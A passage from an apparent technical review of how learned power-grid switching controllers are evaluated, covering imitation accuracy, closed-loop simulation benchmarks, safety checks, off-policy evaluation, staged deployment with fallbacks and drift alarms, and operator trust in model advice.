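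The networks averaged 76.4% accuracy on 59,150 test decisions. The table shows how the controllers performed in operation. In the tests with unplanned outages, a program disconnected one of the six lines at random for four hours, twice a day.

| Controller | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, unplanned outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
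| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |
| Neural network | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.6 ms |
| Neural network with checks | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11 ms |
| The same, with the greedy expert as backup | 99.85% | 93.76% | 33 ms |
| The same, with the N-1 expert as backup | 99.97% | 95.17% | 93 ms |

The neural network disagreed with the experts on almost a quarter of decisions, but it completed over 96% of the days that had no outages. On days with unplanned outages, it did better than the greedy expert and worse than the N-1 expert, which is plausible for a model that learned from both. The N-1 expert wasn't designed for a grid that already has a line out, so the greedy expert replaced it during outages.

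The controller checks the network's chosen action by simulating it before carrying it out. If the action would overload a line and raise the highest loading, the controller does nothing instead. Without unplanned outages, this prevented 72% of the failed days, so most of those failures probably began with a single bad action that one simulation could catch. With unplanned outages, it prevented only 24%. In the last two rows of the table, an expert takes over whenever a line exceeds its limit, and this combination beats both experts under unplanned outages.

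### Why accuracy was low and operation good

De Jong and colleagues attributed the low accuracy partly to class imbalance. The experts used a few actions very often, and the network chose the rare ones even less often than the experts did. But the network was also wrong on common actions, with an accuracy of only 61.1% on the fifth most common.

The other cause is overlap, where the experts chose different actions in nearly identical states. The researchers looked up the most similar state to each of 2,500 validation cases. If the expert had chosen the same action in both, the network's accuracy was 93%. If not, it was 44%. The network's overall validation accuracy was 78.6%, so the expert actions must have differed in about 30% of cases. The researchers suspect they differed because the experts' simulations used forecasts of the next five minutes that the network didn't receive. If so, the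 network could not have copied the experts exactly, which is a condition of Foster and colleagues' result.

The follow-up paper, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025), proposes two reasons why operation was good anyway. First, a wrong prediction often doesn't make the day fail, since overlap suggests that several actions would have worked. The N-1 expert made 51,716 decisions in the 1,000 scenarios without outages, fewer than two a day. If the network faced about as many and got 24% of them wrong, it made roughly 12 errors for every day that failed. The estimate is rough because the 24% also covers grids with a line out.

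Second, errors can cluster on a few difficult days that require many unusual decisions. Suppose a controller makes two correct decisions on each of 49 easy days and 30 wrong ones on a single hard day. It gets 98 of 128 decisions right, an accuracy of 77%, but completes 49 of the 50 days, or 98%.

### Accuracy as a ranking

The follow-up also compared the original network with two graph neural networks. The basic version represents only the present connections between components, while the extended version also represents those that switching could create. The table shows accuracy and days completed under unplanned outages, first for the six lines in the training data and then for two other lines.

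| Model | Accuracy, familiar outages | Days completed | Accuracy, new outages | Days completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 76.6% | 86.33% | 34.7% | 83.74% |
| Basic graph network | 73.0% | 85.34% | 61.1% | 86.06% |
| Extended graph network | 78.5% | 87.76% | 65.1% | 88.02% |
| Extended graph network trained on the new outages | – | – | 80.7% | 92.72% |

Accuracy ranked the models correctly in both settings. It is best suited to comparisons like this one, where the models learned from the same kind of expert and differed mainly in how well they copied it. It was a much poorer guide to the size of the differences. On the new outages, the ordinary network's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, but the share of days it completed fell by only 2.6 points.

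That comparison understates the harm from the drop in accuracy. The line was out all day in the accuracy test but for at most eight hours in operation. The new outages were also easier to handle, and the greedy expert's result rose from 81.79% to 86.30%. Relative to that expert, the ordinary network went from 4.5 points ahead to 2.6 points behind. Simulation again narrowed the gaps, and with the N-1 expert as backup, all three original models completed between 94% and 96% of days with new outages.

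### Labels that credit several good actions

If several actions are good, a developer can include them all in the training label. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, did this on a 118-bus grid with 2,030 possible actions. Their greedy expert already simulated every action a, so they kept all the results. If ρ(a) is the highest line loading after action a, its share of the label is

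Ψ(a) = exp((1 − ρ(a))/τ) / Σ exp((1 − ρ(b))/τ)

where the sum covers all actions b, and τ = 0.01 controls how quickly the share falls as the loading rises. If three actions lead to loadings of 85%, 86% and 95%, they get shares of 73%, 27% and almost nothing. A conventional hard label would give everything to the first action and treat the other two as equally wrong.

Hassouna and colleagues tested the models on 52 one-week scenarios, each with 20 random variations. In their scoring system, doing nothing earns 0 and completing every scenario earns 80, with up to 20 more for low costs and energy losses.

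| Controller | Average score | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 3.5 days |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 3.6 days |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 4.5 days |
| The same, choosing among its top ten actions by N-1 simulation | 44.43 | 4.5 days |

The models with hard labels did about as well as the expert, while soft labels raised the score by nearly 15%. The researchers suggest that the model learned which actions work in many states, instead of copying choices that were best only by a small margin. All the learned controllers except the N-1 version simulate the network's suggestions in order and carry out the first one that brings every line below 90%, so a good second choice can make up for a poor first one. The study doesn't report imitation accuracy, so it can't show how closely accuracy and survival are related.

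The simulator was rejecting some valid switching actions because they included instructions for disconnected lines. Removing those instructions, a change that no accuracy score would detect, raised an existing controller's score from 37.13 to 39.40 without retraining.

### Different accuracy, equal survival

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), a newer study, reports both measures, again on a 14-bus grid. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning served as the expert for two simpler models, a decision tree and a random forest. The tree chose the expert's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and the forest in 63.3%. In operation, the tree and the forest each completed 59 of 100 three-week episodes, while the expert completed 37.

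Over all 100 episodes, the tree kept the grid running for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804. The similar totals suggest that the two models behaved almost identically, and that their disagreements involved rare states or choices that had little effect. Both may have beaten the expert because the expert sometimes picked a worse action at random, while the models always took their first choice. The study has only one training run, so a different expert might give a different result. Survival time also doesn't capture every risk. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly loaded a line to over 120% of its limit.

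Developers can make the offline score more informative by simulating both the model's action and the expert's in each test state, and counting a disagreement as an error only if the model's action leaves a line overloaded and the expert's doesn't. At the speeds de Jong and colleagues report, this would take about 20 minutes for their whole test set. The revised score gives equivalent actions equal credit, but it still covers only states the expert reached and only one step ahead.

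Accuracy can therefore understate a controller's performance, as it did for the random forest, or overstate it. A perfect copy of the greedy expert on the 14-bus grid would have an accuracy of 100% but complete only 81.79% of days with unplanned outages. The neural network completed more of these days with an accuracy of 76.4%.

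## Closed-loop simulation and its limits

A closed-loop simulation lets a model operate a simulated grid, so it captures the compounding errors that imitation accuracy misses. But the result depends on how well the simulator represents the real grid.

### One episode, step by step

Much of the research on learned switching uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. A single run is called an episode:

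1. The simulator loads a starting state, which includes the topology, the demand at each point and the output of each generator.
2. The model receives this state and returns an action, such as moving a line to another busbar, or does nothing.
3. The simulator checks the action against its rules. For example, a line that has just tripped must stay out for a cooldown period, and a generator can change its output only gradually.
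4. The simulator applies the action, moves demand and renewable output forward by five minutes, and calculates the new voltages and flows. A test of stability after a fault would need a dynamic simulation at this point, with much shorter steps.
5. It compares the flows with the line limits and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long.
6. If the grid splits or can't meet demand, the episode ends. Otherwise the model receives the new state and the process repeats from step 2.
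7. At the end, a program calculates the scores.

A simulator's rules can determine whether a mistake matters. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, together carry 210 MW to a town, and the model disconnects one by mistake. The other two now carry 105 MW each. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on Grid2Op, disconnects a line after more than two overloaded steps. If the cooldown before the model can reconnect the line is one step, it can do so in time. If the cooldown is an hour, the other two lines trip and the town loses its supply.

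### Scores and baselines

The usual score is the survival rate, the share of an episode's steps that the grid completes. It doesn't measure overloads, the cost of changing generator output or the number of switching actions, so evaluators should report these separately. The number of actions matters because engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out, as Marchesini and colleagues note.

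Evaluators should also report the reward in the worst episode. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree earned 23% more reward than the network on average, but only 1% more in its worst episode.

Survival time doesn't distinguish between controllers that all reach the end of an episode. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) stopped every episode after 200 steps, or less than 17 hours of simulated time. On the larger grid, all four controllers survived every step, even those without a safety check. But their average peak line loading ranged from 87% to 98%, so some came closer to the limit than others.

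A survival rate also needs to be compared with baselines. The simplest is doing nothing, and the next is a fixed rule, such as reconnecting lines as soon as the cooldown ends. A third is a conventional solver, but solvers are difficult to apply to switching. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that the number of possible topologies is difficult for optimisation methods to handle, and that many simplify the physics or allow switching at only a few substations. Researchers therefore often use exhaustive one-step simulation instead, as in the greedy experts described earlier.

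### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which RTE launched to encourage research on learned grid control, ran from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submitted controllers for the Grid2Op simulator, and few of the successful ones relied on a neural network alone. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that every winner since the first competition has used a loading threshold below which the controller does nothing. Programs with no reinforcement learning finished in the top three several times, and a tree search won in 2022.

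Zetto and colleagues compared several types of controller on a 14-bus grid in 28-day episodes. These included DQN and PPO, which are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and a tree search that runs up to 250 simulations per decision and uses a neural network to choose which sequences of actions to explore.

| Controller | Average survival |
|---|---|
| DQN | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generator output | 20.7% |
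| PPO, switching | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, with training in stages | 51.2% |
| PPO, switching, with added rules and a tuned reward | 91.8% |
| Tree search | 92.8% |
| Tree search, rewarded only for survival | 98.4% |

DQN did worse than doing nothing because a bad switching action can cause an overload on a grid that was operating safely. The tree search still survived 89.5% of the time without guidance from its neural network, so most of its performance came from simulating ahead.

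The learned controllers' scores are the best averages they reached during training, so they are somewhat higher than a version fixed in advance would score. The one-point gap (83 steps) between the tree search and the best PPO controller is also too small to matter, since each average has a standard error of about 130 steps if the roughly 100 episodes are independent. The 98.4% result is well outside this margin.

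### RL2Grid

The competitions' entrants used different inputs and action lists, which made their methods hard to compare. RL2Grid standardises both. Its 39 tasks last a month each and cover grids with 14 to 118 substations. Researchers from grid operators in France, Britain and Germany helped design them. In 32 tasks the controller switches lines and busbars, and in the other seven it changes generator output. Some tasks include an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random.

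Marchesini and colleagues tested three learning methods alone and with either of two rules. While every line is below 95% of its limit, the idle rule does nothing, and the recovery rule returns the grid to its original topology one substation at a time. The table shows the survival rates for PPO when it chose from the smallest list of switching actions.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
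|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The idle rule, which is not learned, helped DQN even more, raising its survival on the smallest grid from 7% to 86%. On the larger grids, the best of the nine combinations kept the grid running for less than nine days of the month. These were basic methods with at most 48 hours of training, so specialised controllers could do better. The main results leave out two baselines, doing nothing and one-step simulation, which makes it hard to judge how much the learned part contributes.

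When PPO was penalised for overloads during training, it overloaded lines on the 14-substation grid more severely than it did without the penalties. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task so difficult that the model never learned to operate the grid well.

### Checking actions before they take effect

Another approach is to block a learned controller's dangerous actions. Malik's safety shield simulates each proposed action, as de Jong and colleagues' controller did, and rejects it if a line would exceed 98% of its limit. On a 14-bus grid with forced outages, an ordinary PPO controller survived an average of 50 of 200 steps, a shielded one 158, and a shielded two-level controller all 200. These averages come from only 20 short episodes.

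Simulating every action takes too long on a large grid. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, therefore trained a graph neural network to predict the highest line loading r̂(a) after each action a. When the grid comes close to a limit, their controller keeps only the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predictions. It then adjusts the score ℓ(a) that a second network gives to each remaining action:

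adjusted score = ℓ(a) − (β/τ) · r̂(a)

The constants β and τ set how much the predicted loading counts. The controller is more likely to choose actions with higher adjusted scores.

On the 14-bus grid, this controller completed all seven days of every test episode, as did exhaustive one-step simulation. On a 36-bus grid with almost 67,000 possible actions, it earned 94.6% of the exhaustive simulation's reward in about 1/200 the time. It was less successful on the 118-bus grid, where it lasted a day and a half on average. PPO lasted nine hours, and a version of a winning 2023 competition entry lasted two and a half days.

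Dogoulis and Cordy used only five test episodes per grid, so small differences could be due to chance. Their filter offers less protection than a simulation, because the neural network can wrongly predict a low loading for a dangerous action.

### Language-model agents and physical evidence

Developers have recently begun to build language-model agents that read a request, run grid software and write a report. A question-answering test would compare the agent's answer with a stored one. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to have checked its answer by simulation.

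In its pilot test, an agent has to find the 20 most damaging pairs of line outages on a 39-bus grid, out of 1,035 possible pairs. It can run an exact power-flow calculation, which the benchmark calls validation, on only 80 of them. Two quicker tools rank the pairs approximately, but their results don't count as evidence. A hidden program calculates the true severity of every pair and scores the report:

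submitted recall = (worst pairs in the report) / 20

evidence-backed recall = (worst pairs in the report that the agent also validated) / 20

found recall = (worst pairs that the agent validated) / 20

An agent that correctly guesses ten of the pairs without running a calculation has a submitted recall of 50% but an evidence-backed recall of 0%. It would also score 50% on a question-answering test.

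| Agent | Pairs validated | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that checks the most heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random selection | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A simple script beat every language model. Command-R found more of the worst pairs than Qwen3.5 but submitted a report in only one of its eight runs, so it received almost no credit. Agents could also propose changes to generator output, which the hidden program then simulated. None of the language models proposed any, but one script's changes reduced the average severity of the worst pairs by 7.7%.

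Mylonas and colleagues don't present the pilot as a final ranking of models. The pilot uses the simplified DC equations, so it ignores voltage problems, and the agent analyses one fixed state instead of operating the grid over time. The benchmark defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs missing from the evidence-backed report. The pilot counts 52 pairs as dangerous, but a report can include only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%.

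RTE plans a broader evaluation of its own agent software. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose testing the tools without an agent, then the agent's complete workflow, then its usefulness to RTE's engineers. They have not yet published quantitative results.

### What the simulator assumes

A simulator is also a model, and a controller can do well in simulation by relying on something that isn't true of the real grid. Grid2Op lets a controller connect any line, generator or load to either busbar of its substation. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real substations have fewer options. They also note that the simulator disconnects a line only after it has been overloaded for several steps, whereas operators try to prevent overheating above all else. A controller that regularly overloads a line for five minutes may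 get a good survival rate but would be unacceptable in a control room.

Demand in Grid2Op follows a time series prepared in advance and doesn't respond to prices, forecasts or the controller's actions, so the simulator can't reproduce the feedback effects of performative prediction. Researchers also usually give the controller exact measurements of the whole grid, while a control room works with delayed, noisy and sometimes missing data. An evaluator can add noise and delays to the model's inputs and see how quickly survival falls.

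A controller that checks its actions by simulation has a further advantage in closed-loop tests, because the same program also determines what happens next. On a real grid, the simulated and actual results would differ. If the controller's model of the grid underestimates flows by 3%, a shield that allows predicted line loadings of up to 98% will accept actions that load a line to 101%. Evaluators can test for this by giving the controller slightly wrong line parameters.

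The test grids are also small. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses, and results on a 14-bus grid have been a poor guide even to results on 36-bus or 118-bus grids. Randomly chosen outage scenarios can also miss the worst one. If an opponent disconnects one of 100 lines at random twice a day for 28 days, there is a 57% chance that it never picks a given line. To assess N-1 security, the evaluator has to test the loss of every line.

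Some simplifications make the simulated task harder than the real one. Operators can phone a power station or ask a neighbouring operator for help, which a simulated controller can't do.

### Real equipment and recorded disturbances

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with a real device, such as a protection relay running a learned model. A specialized computer simulates the grid in real time, often in steps of about 50 microseconds. Amplifiers turn the simulated voltages and currents into real signals at the relay's terminals. If the relay sends a trip signal, the computer opens the simulated breaker and calculates how the grid responds.

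Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real device to a simulated grid, can reveal problems that don't appear in an ordinary simulation. For example, a model might take 5 milliseconds to detect a fault on a developer's computer but 30 on the relay's slower processor, and the breaker might need another 50 to open. If the fault has to clear within 70 milliseconds, the model passes the software test at 55 milliseconds but fails on the relay at 80. Engineers can test control-room software similarly by connecting it to simulated telemetry through the usual communication links. Because the grid is still simulated, these tests don't correct errors in the load or generator models.

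Engineers check the grid model against recorded disturbances. For example, they set the simulator to the state of the grid just before a large power station tripped, simulate the trip, and compare the resulting frequency, voltages and flows with the recordings. If the real frequency fell to 49.6 Hz but the simulated one fell only to 49.8 Hz, the simulated grid is more robust than the real one. Engineers can then adjust the model and test it on a different event.

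A simulator that reproduces one recorded event may still be wrong about others, because the errors from several wrong settings can cancel out in a single event. Recordings of severe disturbances are also rare, and there are none for grid topologies that no operator has used but a learned controller may choose.

### Why operators' records can't replace a simulator

Grid operators have years of records of the grid's state, what staff did and what happened next, but these records can't show what would have happened if staff had done something else. If staff always reduced a generator's output when a certain line was overloaded, the records contain no evidence about the effect of switching a busbar instead.

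If operators sometimes made different choices in similar states, an evaluator can give those cases more weight. This is called off-policy evaluation. Let μ(a | x) be the probability that operators take action a in state x, π(a | x) the probability that the new model would take it, and r the result, such as the cost. The estimated average result under the new model is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] · rᵢ

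where the sum covers the n recorded decisions. Suppose operators switched a busbar in 5% of similar overloads and the model would always do so. In 1,000 recorded overloads, about 50 cases get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and the other 950 get a weight of zero. The estimate therefore relies on 50 cases. If operators never switched the busbar, μ is zero for that action, and the formula can't estimate its result however many records there are.

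For a controller that acts repeatedly, the weight for a sequence of decisions is the product of their individual ratios. If operators have an 80% chance of choosing the model's action each time, and there are 14 decisions in a week, they match the model's actions in every decision in only 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, of weeks, which is about two weeks in a year of records.

The formula also assumes that the records include everything that influenced the operators. If they switched a busbar only after learning by phone that a storm would miss the area, the results will make switching look safer than it is. An evaluator can simulate the actions missing from the records, but then the answer depends on the simulator again.

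### Testing an offline metric directly

A developer who wants to know whether an offline metric predicts closed-loop performance can score many models both ways and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, if there are no ties. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.

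Research on self-driving cars offers a study design that power-system research could follow. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for eight driving systems, each tested both on recorded traffic and in a simulator where other vehicles respond. They excluded systems whose two scores came from different configurations. They compared several offline metrics and counted the pairs of systems that each metric ranked in the wrong order. The main weaknesses are that the sample is small and that the systems differed in their sensors and training data as well as their planning methods.

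A similar study for grid switching could work as follows:

1. Train about 30 controllers with different architectures, amounts of data and random seeds.
2. Calculate each offline metric on the same test states.
3. Run every controller through the same episodes, including any safety checks it would have in use.
4. Calculate the rank correlation for each metric, both across all the controllers and within each architecture.
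5. Compare the controller that each metric ranks first with the one that performs best in the closed loop.

The last step is necessary because a developer can choose the wrong model even when the correlation is high. If a metric ranks five models correctly except for swapping the best two, ρ is still 0.9, but the developer picks the second-best model. Testing more models also makes the estimated correlation more precise. A measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.94 with eight models and 0.45 to 0.85 with 30.

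The grid studies described earlier compare too few controllers to show whether offline accuracy predicts closed-loop performance. Accuracy ranked de Jong and colleagues' three neural networks correctly, but a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six. Dmitruka and Freivalds had only two imitators, which survived equally long despite their different accuracies. The imitators chose one of the expert's top three actions in 99.9% and 93.8% of states, a much smaller gap than in accuracy. Top-three agreement would therefore be a good metric to include in a larger study.

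## Trial operation, monitoring and the rules for deployment

A model that does well in simulation still needs a trial on the real grid, because the simulator may be wrong. An operator can run the trial in four stages. The first is shadow operation, in which the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. In the second, the model advises operators, who decide what to do. In the third, it acts automatically within narrow limits, and in the fourth, it is used more widely.

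*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries, recommends a similar order. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Owners should first test a model on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems outside production, including real hardware. They should move it into production, for additional testing, only after both stages.

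### Shadow operation

A shadow trial has four steps:

1. The control room sends a copy of its live measurements to the model over a one-way link, so the model cannot reach a breaker or a generator.
2. The model produces its output within the time that an operator would have.
3. A program stores the inputs as they arrived, the output, the model's version and the time it took. It also stores what the operators did.
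4. Engineers later compare forecasts with the actual values. They check security labels and proposed actions by simulating them from the stored grid state.

The third step matters because archives are often more complete than live data. Suppose a model issues a forecast at 10:05, but the meter readings for 10:00 arrive at 10:07. The archive lists those readings under 10:00, so an offline test would let the model use them even though it wouldn't have them in live operation. A shadow trial also reveals frozen sensors, late weather forecasts, software crashes and any changes to the grid since the model was trained.

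However, shadow operation can't show the effect of the model's own output. In the earlier example, large users cut their demand by 0.5 MW for each MW by which a published forecast exceeds 900 MW. If the operator publishes the existing model's forecast of 1,000 MW, users cut 50 MW and demand falls to 950 MW. A new model that has learned how users respond to the existing one forecasts 950 MW and has no error in the shadow trial. But if the operator published that forecast instead, users would cut only 25 MW, demand would be 975 MW and the error would be 25 MW.

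A controller in shadow operation receives only states produced by the operators' actions. If it would have opened a breaker at 9:00 but the operators reduced a generator's output instead, its next input at 9:05 reflects the operators' decision. The trial therefore has the same weakness as imitation accuracy. Engineers can simulate an hour of the controller's actions from each stored state. This gives realistic starting points, but the later states again depend on the simulator.

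### Advice, limited automatic action and wider use

Once operators see the model's advice, engineers can measure how often operators accept it, how long they take and whether the grid runs better. Feedback also begins, because accepted advice changes the grid. ERCOT's two forecasting tools are at this stage.

Good results at this stage don't show that the model could work without operators. Suppose 1 in 100 of its suggestions is harmful and operators catch 90% of those. Then 1 suggestion in 1,000 causes harm, but without the operators the rate would be ten times as high. If operators became less careful after a quiet year and caught only half of the harmful suggestions, the rate would rise to 1 in 200 even though the model hadn't changed.

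Limited automatic action removes this protection for a small set of decisions. The operator might let the model switch busbars at one substation, at most twice an hour, and only when a power-flow calculation predicts no overload. This shows whether the equipment carries out the commands, how the grid responds and whether one action makes the next decision harder. The trial can't test actions outside these limits, or show how several controllers would affect one another, because it involves only one substation.

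Those interactions appear only in wider use. Two controllers at neighbouring substations might each relieve their own lines by shifting power onto the other's, or all copies of a model might fail on the same unfamiliar topology. RAND's simulations are a reason to expand slowly, although they are weak evidence about real grids. An operator who adds substations in a random order can also compare those that have the model with those still waiting for it, until every substation has it.

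### Conditions for moving forward and back

An operator should set the conditions for each stage before seeing the results. The table gives an example, with illustrative numbers, for a model that relieves overloaded lines by switching.

| Stage | Conditions for starting | Reasons to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The model does at least as well as current practice in simulation, on storms and topologies held out of training | The data link slows other control-room software |
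| Advice | 12 months in shadow operation, including a summer and a winter peak; an answer within 30 seconds in 99.9% of five-minute intervals | An accepted suggestion causes an overload that the power-flow check did not predict |
| Automatic action at one substation | 300 accepted suggestions without an unpredicted overload; staff can reverse every permitted action within five minutes | One unpredicted overload, or three reversals by staff in a week |
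| Wider use | 12 months at one substation; a simulation of all the planned controllers together, with the loss of each line | Two controllers repeatedly undo each other's actions |

A threshold of 99.9% allows about 105 late answers a year. If they all came during storms, when overloads are most likely, the control room would lack timely answers when it most needed them. The operator should therefore check the busiest hours separately.

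The 300 suggestions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because even with no failures among them, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A controller that acts twice a day takes 730 actions a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about seven failures a year. The next stage therefore permits only reversible actions and keeps the power-flow check.

Every stage after the first also needs a fallback, a way of operating without the model. CISA advises owners to set thresholds below which control returns to a non-AI system, and leaves the values to them. For the switching model, the fallback could have three levels:

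- If a measurement is missing or implausible, the software withholds the model's output for that interval.
- If the power-flow check rejects an action, the existing procedure takes over until the overload clears.
- If the check rejects three actions in a day, or a drift alarm goes off, the model returns to shadow operation until engineers have found the cause.

The fallback to the existing procedure must start early enough for the procedure to work. If a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes and staff need 6 minutes to relieve it by changing the dispatch, the fallback has to begin within 9 minutes. Staff also take over the grid as the model left it. An unfamiliar busbar arrangement could slow the procedure, so the model should be allowed to use only arrangements that staff have practised with.

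CISA recommends updating existing safety and incident plans to cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. It also suggests contracts that let the operator control when a vendor's AI features are on. Without such a contract, a utility might be unable to turn off a learned function inside a purchased device.

### Drift alarms

Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. For a forecasting model, engineers can detect it from recent errors. One common method, the cumulative sum, adds up errors above a tolerated level. Suppose a model's daily MAPE averages 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If eₜ is the MAPE on day t, the running total is

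Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 2.25)

and the alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds 2.5. On a normal day the total tends to shrink towards zero. If the average error rises to 2.5%, the total grows by about 0.25 a day and the alarm takes about ten days. A rise of 3.4 percentage points, the average for the standard French model in the first month of lockdown, would set it off in one day.

With independent, normally distributed errors, this alarm would be false about once in two and a half years. In practice, days with large errors cluster, for example during a heat wave, so false alarms would be more frequent. Running the same calculation on a simple baseline forecast helps to distinguish drift from weather that is hard to predict. If both forecasts get worse, the weather is probably the cause. If only the model's forecast gets worse, drift is more likely.

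A security classifier's predictions can rarely be compared with real outcomes, but engineers can simulate a random sample of its cases each day. If 1% of cases are insecure, a daily sample of 100 contains one insecure case on average. If recall fell from 95% to 80%, the expected number of misses in a month's samples would rise from 1.5 to 6, so the fall would take weeks to notice. Sampling more cases close to the security limit finds insecure ones faster, though recall on those cases may be lower to begin with.

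The software can also compare live inputs with the training data, without waiting for outcomes. It makes sense for the software to withhold the model's output when the grid's topology is unfamiliar, and to alert engineers only when the weekly share of withheld outputs rises, say from 1% to 5%. An alert for every unfamiliar topology would be impractical on a grid whose topology changes many times a day.

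Retraining complicates the trial because it creates a new model. When a model is retrained daily, as at ERCOT, no version is in service long enough for a year-long trial. The operator instead approves the training routine and an automatic test of each new version. The test could require each day's model to beat a simple baseline on recent days. If the new model failed, the previous day's model would stay in service.

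### What an event-free year proves

Accuracy and workload can be measured in a few months, but serious failures are too rare for that. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

λ_upper = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

A 365-day trial without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about three a year. Showing that it is below one in ten years would take a trial of 30 years without a failure, or about 47 years if one failure occurred.

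Even these figures depend on the favourable assumptions that the model and the grid stay the same, staff notice every failure, and failures are equally likely throughout the year. If the model is at risk of failing only in severe storms and the trial year had five, the useful sample is five storms. If it failed in none of them, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 45% per storm.

Running the trial in several control rooms shortens it. Ten control rooms could collect 30 years of experience in three years. But they would have to use the same model on similar grids, and a flaw that shows up only in a region-wide cold spell could affect all ten at once. Their experience would then provide much less evidence than 30 independent years.

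A trial therefore has to borrow evidence about rare failures from simulation. Engineers can divide the failure rate into two parts:

λ = Σ λₖ · pₖ

Here λₖ is how often dangerous condition k occurs in a year, and pₖ is the probability that the model fails when that condition occurs. λₖ comes from grid records and pₖ from simulation. Suppose a grid has five severe faults a year and the model handles 3,000 simulated ones without failing. The upper limit on pₖ is then about 0.1%, which gives at most 0.005 failures a year, or one in 200 years.

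This result is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. If the simulator leaves out a problem that causes a failure in 1 of 50 real faults, the true rate is one failure in ten years. A one-year trial would have only about a 10% chance of revealing such a failure. The trial is more useful for recording disturbances, delays and missing measurements, which engineers can use to correct the simulator.

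A trial can also show how often live inputs stay within the range covered by a worst-case guarantee from formal verification. If they fall outside it 2% of the time, the fallback has to cover the roughly 175 hours a year when the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Operators and models together

As long as a person decides whether to follow the model, deployed performance depends on that person as well as the model. ERCOT expects decision-support tools to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions, but a test of the model alone can't establish whether their decisions become faster or better informed.

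A more accurate model can even produce worse results. Suppose model A gives correct advice in 95% of cases, and operators correct 80% of its mistakes. Operators then take the wrong action in 1% of cases. Model B is correct in 97% of cases, but because operators have come to trust it, they correct only 20% of its mistakes. They take the wrong action in 2.4% of cases, more than twice as often as with model A.

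Relying on a model too much is called misuse or overtrust, and rejecting useful advice is called disuse. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, developed a way to study both at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In their experiment, an operator works on a simulated grid and has to prevent the limit violations that would follow the loss of a component. A neural network called ACAT recommends actions. The researchers collect several kinds of data:

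- The completion time runs from the appearance of the problem until the operator carries out a plan.
- The action penalty counts how much the operator changes, including switched equipment and adjustments to generation.
- The system penalty adds up how far components are outside their operating limits.
- A chest-worn sensor records the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises. A questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, measures how demanding the operator found the task.
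- Another questionnaire, after each trial, asks whether the tool seemed reliable, competent and understandable, and an interview collects other comments.

Measuring accuracy would have required a single correct answer to compare with the operator's, but there is usually more than one way to deal with a contingency. Wenskovitch and colleagues avoided this problem by using action and system penalties. Their trust questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which can differ from the tool's real performance. An evaluator needs to measure both, because high trust is desirable only if the tool performs well.

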